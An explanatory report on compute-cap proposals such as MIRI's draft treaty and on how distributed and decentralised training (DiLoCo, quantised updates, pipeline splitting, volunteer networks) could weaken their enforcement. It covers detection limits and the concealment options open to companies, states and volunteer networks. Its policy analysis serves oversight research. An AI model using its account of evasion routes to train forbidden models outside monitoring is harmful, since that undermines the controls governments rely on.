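# Distributed Training, Widely Owned Chips and the Enforcement of AI Compute Caps

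## What do compute caps assume about where AI models are trained?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Such caps are usually central to proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive work. They limit computation because it can be estimated before training, when nobody can yet tell how capable the model will be. Large training runs have so far needed thousands of specialised chips in one place, so inspectors who know where the chips are can enforce a cap by checking what they are used for. Enforcement is harder when training is spread across many small sites, or when chips are owned by ordinary buyers, stockpiled or smuggled.

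### Training, FLOP and clusters

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. A language model starts with random weights. The computer takes a batch of text, predicts each next word, compares its predictions with the actual text, and calculates the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error. The full list of these changes is called the gradient. The computer applies the changes and repeats the process with a new batch, many thousands of times. Developers call this long first phase pre-training. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, usually with much less computation.

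Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Speed has a different unit, FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse, and the relation between them does much of the work in any cap:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

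The chips are accelerators, which carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that on 8-bit numbers, which developers now also use for training. Policy papers count different kinds of chips in "H100-equivalents". A cluster is a set of accelerators with fast links between them, working on the same job.

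A single H100 would need 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and by late 2025 the largest known training runs had reached about 5 × 10^26. Developers therefore need many chips at once, and those chips must exchange data constantly. After each batch they combine their separate gradients so that every copy of the model stays the same. A large model also does not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips that hold its parts pass intermediate results back and forth within every batch. Links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second or more. An ordinary internet connection carries a tiny fraction of that, which would leave expensive chips idle while they wait for data. Developers therefore put the chips together in large data centres.

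### Why big buildings are hard to hide

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that argues for a halt to frontier AI development, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains how governments could find AI chips, largely by their electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size needs a substation and large transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. The site also gives off a great deal of waste heat, and technicians, hardware vendors and builders know about it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

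Manufacturing is concentrated too. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside an accelerator. The MIRI draft acknowledges China's domestic supply chain as an exception, but not one that would make monitoring unworkable.

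A cap is easier to enforce when chips are made in few factories and used at few large sites, and training over the internet threatens only the second condition. Monitors can count new chips as they leave a small number of factories, wherever the chips go next, and can see what the chips are doing if they are used at a small number of large sites. If someone could train a forbidden model on a hundred small sites, the factory count would still be accurate, but monitors would learn little from it about how the chips were used. The count would also leave out chips already sold, which governments would first have to locate.

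### MIRI's proposed agreement

The draft has the United States and China lead a coalition that other states would join. It sets limits at several levels, all counted in FLOP per training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must hand over its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.
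- Post-training has its own ceiling of 10^23. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, because the weights of many strong models are already public and nobody can call them back.

These figures are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the ban's threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies them mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. Algorithms are also improving. The computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, so a 10^24 FLOP model trained after the treaty takes effect would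 be better than one trained today, perhaps much better. MIRI acknowledges that the threshold is still a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts.

To enforce the limits, the draft requires states to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster". The registration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025 prices, so few individuals would reach it by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab, and puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs.

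The number 16 comes from the formula above. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban starts, in two years. An unregistered owner could therefore do small training runs freely, but a forbidden one would be very slow. Still, two years is not an enormous margin. The 16-chip threshold looks much stricter when compared with the biggest runs in the world, since 16 chips would need about a thousand years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

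The margin is much smaller for post-training. At the same speed, 16 chips reach the 10^23 limit in 73 days, so one unregistered cluster could exceed it without a partner or a special method for slow links. Registration would not apply, so stopping it would depend on the general prohibition and the chance that somebody reports it.

### What the text forbids, and what inspectors could check

If single small clusters are slow, the obvious thing to do is join them. Twenty-four clusters of 16 chips would reach 10^24 in about a month if slow links cost them nothing. (They do cost something, and how much is the main technical question about training over the internet.) MIRI's definition of a covered cluster already deals with this on paper. It includes any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, and chips count as networked if they meet any one of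 these conditions:

1. they stand in the same place;
2. the bandwidth between their host machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
3. they "are networked to perform workloads together".

The third condition sets no minimum connection speed. A training run over household connections between twenty-four garages would make them a single covered cluster that must be registered, and the run would be illegal once it passed 10^24 operations. Owners may keep small chip stockpiles outside monitored facilities only if they do not network them up to the covered size, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States may not break up a large cluster to keep its pieces below the threshold. The definition counts only operations per second and sets no limit on memory, though a proposed amendment would change that.

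The draft also restricts research into distributed training (across distant sites under one coordinating party) and decentralised training (on hardware that many parties contribute) where such methods would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and lists any training method optimised for widely available or consumer hardware. According to its notes, 16 H100-equivalents is twice the limit that the book called clearly safe.

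MIRI's text does cover distributed training, but that part is harder to enforce. An inspector can check the first condition by visiting a building, and the second by looking at the network equipment. The third depends on what the chips are doing, and it is the only condition that applies to small sites on the internet, since the drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower. To apply it, someone has to know that the machines in one garage are working with the machines in another.

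By MIRI's own estimates, finding 100,000 chips is easy and finding 10,000 probably is too, 1,000 is unclear, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI writes that the 16-chip threshold "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft treaty gives each state 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but its appendix on implementation expects clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take two years. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, the appendix relies on sales records, mandatory reporting, informants and police work, not on satellites or power monitoring.

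The draft's rules for monitored data centres also assume that training needs fast links. Inspectors could let a data centre keep running existing models while restricting the bandwidth between its chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken both this check and the registration threshold, which is one reason the draft restricts research. Another is the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training. If that continued, the cluster size worth monitoring would drop from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and 2 after two. In the July 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still judge the proposal technically sufficient if governments implemented it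 today, but warn that new development methods could weaken it.

### Other caps, and thresholds that are not caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would allow a thousand times more. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; current text March 2025), he wants to prevent superintelligence while leaving most present-day AI legal. Its main policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, sets the cap at 10^27 FLOP and also limits finished models to running at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s.

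The counting rule in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* is broader than MIRI's. The total includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model whose outputs were used as training data, so a developer could not get under the cap by training a small model on the answers of a huge one.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is more centralised. According to *Keep the Future Human*, it would send all frontier development through a single international institution and use categorical prohibitions where Aguirre proposes graduated restrictions. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had earlier worked on a draft of an international treaty to implement a global compute cap. The treaty's main provision bans developing AI systems above a computation threshold.

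The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both set compute thresholds that trigger duties for developers, but neither law prohibits larger training runs. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model and imposes transparency and incident-reporting requirements.

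| Instrument | Level | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| | 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Ban |
| | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting |
| | 10^27 FLOP | Ban |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | All frontier development | Allowed only inside one international institution |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties for the developer |
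| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties for the developer |

Aguirre's chapter does not discuss training across sites. The cap applies to total computation, so it would also cover a run over the internet. But the controls he proposes depend on fast links between chips. One is a list, built into each chip, of the other chips it may connect to. A note explains that this matters because training large models currently takes very high bandwidth between chips. The appendix also reserves its stricter checks, with regular permission from a remote "governor", for hardware in a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, one cluster just under that size would need 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A hundred of them, working together over slow links with no loss of efficiency, would need about four months and would not trigger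 the stricter checks. At that scale, though, the plan's other measures would have more to detect. The operator would own some 100,000 accelerators, and Aguirre would have owners report the total computation on their hardware. Keep the Future Human also relies on the cooperation of a handful of large companies, which is reasonable when the buyer wants that many chips.

*A Narrow Path* relies at least as heavily on detection, because an international institution can keep a monopoly on frontier training only if someone can spot training runs elsewhere.

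### Who might break a cap

How much this matters depends on who is hiding. A company hiding from its own government faces broad legal powers. The authorities can demand sales records from chip distributors, interview technicians, set up sting operations and pay whistleblowers. The company has money and skilled staff and could rent rooms in many places, but its employees and invoices could expose it.

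A state can hide a cluster from other states far more easily than a private group can hide one from its own government, because the police who would find a private cluster work for the state. Other governments must rely on satellites, spies, their own checks of the supply chain and formal inspections. Those inspections may be scarce. *If Anyone Builds It* allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, which seems enough for a few suspicious data centres but far too few for several hundred rented rooms. Scher and colleagues regard concealment by a state as the more critical problem, especially between the United States and China, where each would suspect the other of holding chips back.

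The third actor is a volunteer network, where many people lend their machines to one training run with little or no central coordination. Each member might own only a chip or two. MIRI's draft asks states only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, in practice those above one H100-equivalent. Its timetable for registering owners of a single chip reads "Never", partly because MIRI does not expect many loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters. The whole network would still be a covered cluster under the third condition, so every participant would be taking part in something illegal with hardware that is legal to own. The project would be hard to keep secret because it has to recruit strangers. Shutting it down could be harder than finding it, since there would be no building to inspect and perhaps no owner to fine.

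## How can a model be trained over ordinary internet connections?

A typical household connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. Training a large model over it by the usual method would take millennia. Researchers have greatly cut that time by having nodes exchange updates less often, shrinking the updates, and sending them while the chips keep computing. They have also found ways to split a model across nodes too small to hold it alone. The published tests mostly involve small models and few nodes, and the methods usually reduce model quality somewhat.

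### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Most large runs use data-parallel training. Each node, which may be one machine or a site full of them, holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of every batch. The nodes then average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical and gives the same result as one machine processing the whole batch. Without the averaging, the copies would drift apart as each adapted to its own share of the data. So the nodes have to exchange gradients after every batch, and each gradient is as large as the model because it has one number for each parameter.

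Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked out what this would mean for a home connection in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. For each update a node uploads its gradient and downloads the average, at 32 bits per number:

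2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Communication alone would take about 5,300 years over the whole run, which Epoch rounds to 5,000. Adding nodes would not shorten this, because every node must still send and receive a full gradient for each batch. On the same assumptions, finishing each exchange within ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

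In general:

sending time = (updates ÷ local steps per exchange) × 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

Local steps are the batches a node processes between exchanges. In ordinary training there is one.

### Working alone for many steps

The simplest way to reduce communication is to let each node train by itself for a while and average the copies of the model only occasionally. This is called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that it can learn as fast per batch as full synchronisation while cutting the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. For 235,000 updates, that would be a factor of nearly 500. But the proof covers convex problems, where the error surface is a single bowl with one lowest level. The error surface of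 a neural network is far more irregular, so experiments were needed to show whether the saving carried over to language models.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, adapted the idea to language models. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and one round goes like this:

1. All M nodes start from the same weights, θ_old. Each trains alone for H batches with AdamW, a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and ends with its own weights, θ_m.
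2. Each node calculates how far it has moved, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m, and the nodes average these differences into a single Δ.
3. Each node treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it to θ_old with a second, "outer" optimiser. All nodes now hold the same new weights and begin again.

The outer optimiser uses momentum, so each shared update carries over part of the previous ones. This gives much better models than averaging the weights. DiLoCo has little theoretical support, since Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. With eight nodes and a standard collection of web text, Douillard and colleagues matched fully synchronised training with 500 times less communication.

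With 500 local steps between exchanges, the DeepSeek-V3 example needs 470 exchanges instead of 235,000. Each still takes 8 days, so together they take about 11 years.

### Sending smaller updates

The next step is to cut the number of bits per parameter by rounding each number to a shorter format, which is called quantisation. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent updates in a 4-bit format with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent. This format keeps the direction of each change but rounds its size to a power of two. The receiving nodes add up the updates at 32-bit precision, and the quantisation did not make the models worse.

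At 4 bits, each exchange in the example takes about one day, and the total falls to 16 months.

| How nodes exchange updates | Exchanges | Time for each | Total sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, after every batch | 235,000 | 8 days | about 5,300 years |
| 32 bits, after every 500 batches | 470 | 8 days | about 11 years |
| 4 bits, after every 500 batches | 470 | 1 day | about 16 months |

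Nobody has trained a model of this size in this way, and the tests of these two savings used models of at most a few billion parameters. Ordinary training often sends 16-bit gradients already, in which case the last step cuts the data sent fourfold rather than eightfold.

Compression loses information, but nodes can recover some of it with error feedback. Each node keeps the difference between the update it calculated and the rounded version it sent, and adds that difference to its next update. Suppose the format allows only whole units and a weight needs to move by 0.4 of a unit each round. With plain rounding, the node would always send zero. With error feedback, it has 0.8 to send in the second round, rounds that up to one unit, and subtracts the extra 0.2 from its next update.

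There seems to be a limit to how few bits can be used, at least with simple rounding. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested shorter number formats on a 2-billion-parameter model. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error on held-out text by 0.09 per cent. Two bits raised it by 32 per cent and one bit by 83 per cent, which made the models useless for some tasks.

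Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers and sends, for example, only the largest changes. The evidence is mixed. In the Streaming DiLoCo tests, setting values to zero did markedly worse than lowering the precision, especially when the values were chosen at random. Epoch AI is more hopeful and points to SparseLoCo, which combines sparsification, quantisation and local steps. Developers have begun to use SparseLoCo in a large run.

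### Sending while computing

Even compressed updates slow training if the nodes have to stop and wait for them. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across several sites. The nodes worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then took 7 minutes to synchronise, so they spent about a sixth of the time waiting.

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of the wait. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises them on a staggered schedule. With two fragments and 100 local steps, the nodes send the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets its 100 local steps, but the nodes send less data at a time. They also keep training while a fragment is in transit, so the copy they sent is slightly out of date when the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later. Each node then applies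 the outer update and blends the result with its own current version of that fragment. Delays of up to ten steps reduced quality by less than 0.2 per cent, but Douillard and colleagues recommend no more than five.

The Streaming DiLoCo paper compares its method with data-parallel training by using each to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, with two replicas (copies of the model that train separately). Data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo about 11, a 400-fold reduction. Both models ended with a loss of 2.45 (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). The paper estimates that over a 1 gigabit link, the data-parallel run would take 1,097 hours and the Streaming DiLoCo run less than 9.

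Overlap lets the nodes compute during the 16 months of communication in the DeepSeek-V3 example, though they still send the same amount of data. The run then lasts about as long as the slower of the two activities, rather than the sum of both. If the computing takes 16 months or more, the slow link adds almost no time.

The parts of the method also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without dividing the model into fragments. This saved hardly any time over slow links, because five steps do not allow enough time to send a whole model. Training also became unstable and failed after 900 steps in one configuration and 500 in another. Multiplying the savings from separate papers is therefore risky, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the techniques have not yet been tested in combination or at scale.

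The required link speed depends on how quickly the nodes compute. In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips busy 95 per cent of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300. Even 1 to 5 gigabits per second is far more than a home connection offers, because the simulation assumes groups of fast chips that finish each step in seconds. Slower nodes take longer to finish their local steps, so they can use slower links.

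### Splitting the model across nodes

Every method so far requires each node to hold the whole model, which is often the harder condition to meet. During training, a node stores the weights and two more numbers per weight for the optimiser. At 32 bits each, that is 12 bytes per parameter, or about 8 terabytes for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the node at the end of the 60 megabit line would need about a hundred H100s to store the model. The 5,000-year example therefore combines a household connection with hardware that no household owns. The 16 H100s at MIRI's registration threshold have room for roughly 100 billion parameters at that precision. Lower precision raises this limit, but DiLoCo reduces it by adding two more numbers per parameter, the shared weights and the outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of those in ordinary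 computer memory.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that the model itself has to be divided if volunteers have one graphics card each. Data centres already divide models, usually by splitting each layer across several chips, which must all exchange data with one another. This exchange is the main reason their chips need links approaching a terabyte per second.

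Pipeline parallelism is a better fit for slow links. The first node holds the first few layers, the next node the following layers, and so on. Each node passes its results, called activations, to the next, and after the last layer the gradients travel back along the chain. Nodes therefore communicate only with their neighbours. But they must do so during every batch, so nodes within a chain can't work alone for hundreds of steps as they do in DiLoCo, and one node dropping out can break the chain.

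Larger models need less communication relative to computation, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations passed between nodes but quadruples the computation inside each node. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) used this in *SWARM Parallelism*, a system for training on unreliable machines. Several nodes can serve each stage of the pipeline, and the system sends work along temporary, randomly chosen routes that it rearranges when a node fails. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters (about 13 billion counting each reuse of the same weights) over links slower than 200 megabits per second. They used T4s, a cheap older Nvidia chip, rented from a provider that could withdraw them at any moment.

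The traffic that remains is hard to compress. An error in a compressed gradient affects one update, but errors in compressed activations build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research, 2025) avoids this by restricting what each layer sends to a small set of directions, so the data is compact from the start. This approach, known as Protocol Models, cut the traffic between parts of the model by up to 100 times. In tests, models with billions of parameters, trained on low-end chips with 80 megabit connections, learned as well per step as the same models in a data centre with 100 gigabit links. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), by the same researchers, describes pipeline training over the internet as "well established". That seems generous, as the examples Epoch found at the end of 2025 had about 8 billion parameters,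 but the method is no longer just a laboratory experiment.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that developers now use largely to improve a model's reasoning. The current model generates many attempts at each problem, a program scores them against one another, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and the machines that do this don't need to communicate with one another. They occasionally download new weights and send back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient.

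The generating machines do not have to wait for new weights either. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can download the next version while they generate. Generation also takes more chip time than calculating the updates because memory speed limits it, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run post-trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model using attempts from more than 800 nodes. It discarded any group of attempts whose scores gave the model nothing to learn from, which required even more generation per update. The generating nodes used about four times as much computation as the training nodes.

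The download is still slow on a home connection. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 64 gigabytes, which takes almost two and a half hours at 60 megabits per second. Each generating node must also have enough memory to hold the model, or split the model with other nodes in a pipeline. Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

The worry for a cap is that someone could download an existing model and skip pre-training, the phase that most needs synchronisation. Under MIRI's draft, only the separate 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training would apply to such a run.

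### What is lost with more nodes and more local steps

Nodes that train alone drift apart, and averaging does not fully undo this. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with up to eight replicas, each working alone for 30 steps, and searched for the best settings for each. They used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to four replicas. The table gives the change in loss relative to data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

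| Model size (parameters) | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as models get larger. With two replicas, the larger models came out slightly ahead. With four, though, the improvement stopped at 4 billion parameters and the 10-billion-parameter model did slightly worse, so the penalty may not disappear for frontier models.

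These percentages look trivial, but loss falls slowly as computation rises, so a small gap can be expensive to close. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that going from one node to eight costs about as much as cutting the training compute 1.5-fold. One can check this with the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data, in which N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

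loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Eight replicas raise the predicted loss by 2.4 per cent. To offset this, the model would have to be about 28 per cent larger. Charles and colleagues train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens would also rise by 28 per cent, and the computation would be multiplied by 1.28 squared, or about 1.6. This is close to Epoch's figure. The measured gap in loss at 2.4 billion parameters corresponds to a smaller multiplier, about 1.35.

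Epoch extends its estimate to 10,000 nodes and gets a sixfold penalty, while the fitted formula gives a penalty of nearly ninefold. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, which covers at most eight replicas. If the sixfold figure is right, a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP over 10,000 nodes would produce a model no better than one from an efficient single-site run of 10^24 FLOP. The distributed run's quality-adjusted compute would therefore be 10^24 FLOP, but under a cap on total FLOP, like MIRI's, it would count as 6 × 10^24.

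Longer stretches of local training also raise the loss. Charles and colleagues varied the number of local steps from 1 to 300. The loss was highest with a single step, because of an oddity of the outer optimiser. Beyond that, it rose with the number of steps, though less steeply for larger models. Their main results, and therefore Epoch's figure of 1.5, come from runs with 30 local steps. The 500 steps that bring the DeepSeek-V3 example down to 11 years would add a further penalty, which they did not measure.

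These results also make large runs easier to plan. The best setting for the outer optimiser depended on the number of replicas and local steps but hardly at all on model size, so a developer can find it with small runs.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every node must still reach the same point before the group can combine its updates, so one slow or broken node holds up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Google is interested in using it in its own data centres, where there are now so many chips that some are always failing, but nodes on the internet are even less reliable.

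The system consists of "learners", each a group of chips with its own copy of the model, and a central program called the syncer, which needs only ordinary processors. The model is split into 24 fragments, and one is due to be synchronized at each step. The syncer collects that fragment from whichever learners have reported. It can proceed with only one, but waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since the last exchange, applies the outer update and sends the new fragment back to all of them. The learners never stop to wait. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one, then catches up on the updates it missed during the transfer.

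Averaging the updates of many learners also makes the combined update too short. The updates point in almost perpendicular directions, so an ordinary average of M of them is shorter than each one by a factor of roughly the square root of M, which leaves about a quarter of the length with 16 learners. Decoupled DiLoCo restores the length by averaging lengths and directions separately. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

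Training with eight learners gave results close to those of data-parallel training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, the model trained with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text tasks, against 67.8 for data-parallel training, and 55.3 on image tasks, against 56.2. For a 2-billion-parameter model, training with sixteen learners gave slightly worse results than training with eight, mainly on image tasks.

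Douillard, Rush and colleagues used only thousands of real chips, so they simulated the failures. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means one fails every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88 per cent of the chip time went into useful training, compared with 58 per cent for data-parallel training that could continue on the remaining chips after each failure. Google's announcement (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*) gives 27 per cent for data-parallel training, which matches the paper's figure for a system that could not do this. The final models were about equally good.

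Mixed hardware also worked. Four learners ran on one generation of Google's own AI chips and four on another, and the slowest were 18 per cent behind the fastest before the team deliberately added more variation. Waiting for every learner wasted 16 per cent of the chip time. Going ahead with the first one to report wasted none but made the model much worse, with image scores falling from 37.6 to 25.7. The short wait for latecomers brought the score back to 37.0 with no time lost. Learners can also join and leave during a run. In one test, raising the number of learners from 4 to 16 for half the computation cut the run to 62 per cent of the normal time.

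The most direct evidence on distance is a 12-billion-parameter model that the team trained with eight learners in four US regions, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard describes that bandwidth as within reach of existing internet connections between data centres. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one place. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody would attempt data-parallel training without reserving more bandwidth. The links' bandwidth was well below the 25 gigabits per second at which MIRI's draft counts chips as networked on bandwidth alone.

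## How large have training runs over the internet become?

Covenant-72B, the largest finished training run over the internet with a published size, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thousandth as much as the biggest runs inside data centres, but almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Several groups have since announced larger models, but have trained them only briefly or not yet at all.

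### The runs so far

A pre-training run takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The table applies the same rule to Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B. The quality scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Most of the scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models in the same way.

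| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Nodes | MMLU score, with a centrally trained model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 32.7 (LLaMA-2-7B: 41.7) |
| Protocol Models 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 (Epoch's range) | no count given | no score; matched data-centre training per step in tests |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | approved participants | 24.2 (LLaMA-2-7B: 41.7) |
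| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | reinforcement learning only | more than 800 | not applicable; it started from a finished model |
| Covenant-72B | Sept 2025 to early 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 at a time | 67.1 (LLaMA-2-70B: 65.6) |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 single chips | none; stopped after two days |
| Teutonic-I | June to Aug 2026 | 8.6 billion | unknown | separate competitors | 75.3, self-reported |

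INTELLECT-1 showed that a small group could keep a 10-billion-parameter model synchronised across distant sites. Lidin and colleagues report that each synchronisation took 8.3 minutes with all 14 nodes, so the chips were busy 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI puts each synchronisation at 7 minutes. The model was weak, scoring about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation.

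It is harder to say how much the distance between clusters reduced efficiency. A comment on the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* criticises the efficiency tests that Prime Intellect published earlier. The comparison run on a single cluster stopped after 88,000 steps, and eight clusters given the same amount of computation would have barely begun to improve. So the tests could not show how well the eight clusters used their chips.

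Consilience, from Nous Research, is larger but did worse. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing, though its scores on easier tests of common sense are well above chance. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the first run and describe the project as ongoing, so these may not be its final scores.

The organisers of both these runs approved each participant, so strangers could not join. INTELLECT-2 had many more nodes, but they only generated attempts for reinforcement learning on an existing model.

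Pluralis has come closest to training a model on a crowd of ordinary people's hardware. In a 2025 run that anyone could join, it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world, splitting the model so that no card had to hold all of it. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of decentralised training, describes a Pluralis run of June 2026 with 8 billion parameters and thousands of cards of mixed types. That is a large number of cards, but the model is about the same size as the 2025 one.

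### Covenant-72B and its participants

Covenant AI, a company that grew out of a project called Templar, launched its 72-billion-parameter run on 12 September 2025. Templar's *Checkpoint One* says the team had previously trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Every node held a complete copy of the model on at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips a generation newer than the H100. The node trained alone for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates compressed 146-fold. The exchange took about 70 seconds on connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, so the chips were busy about 94 per cent of the time.

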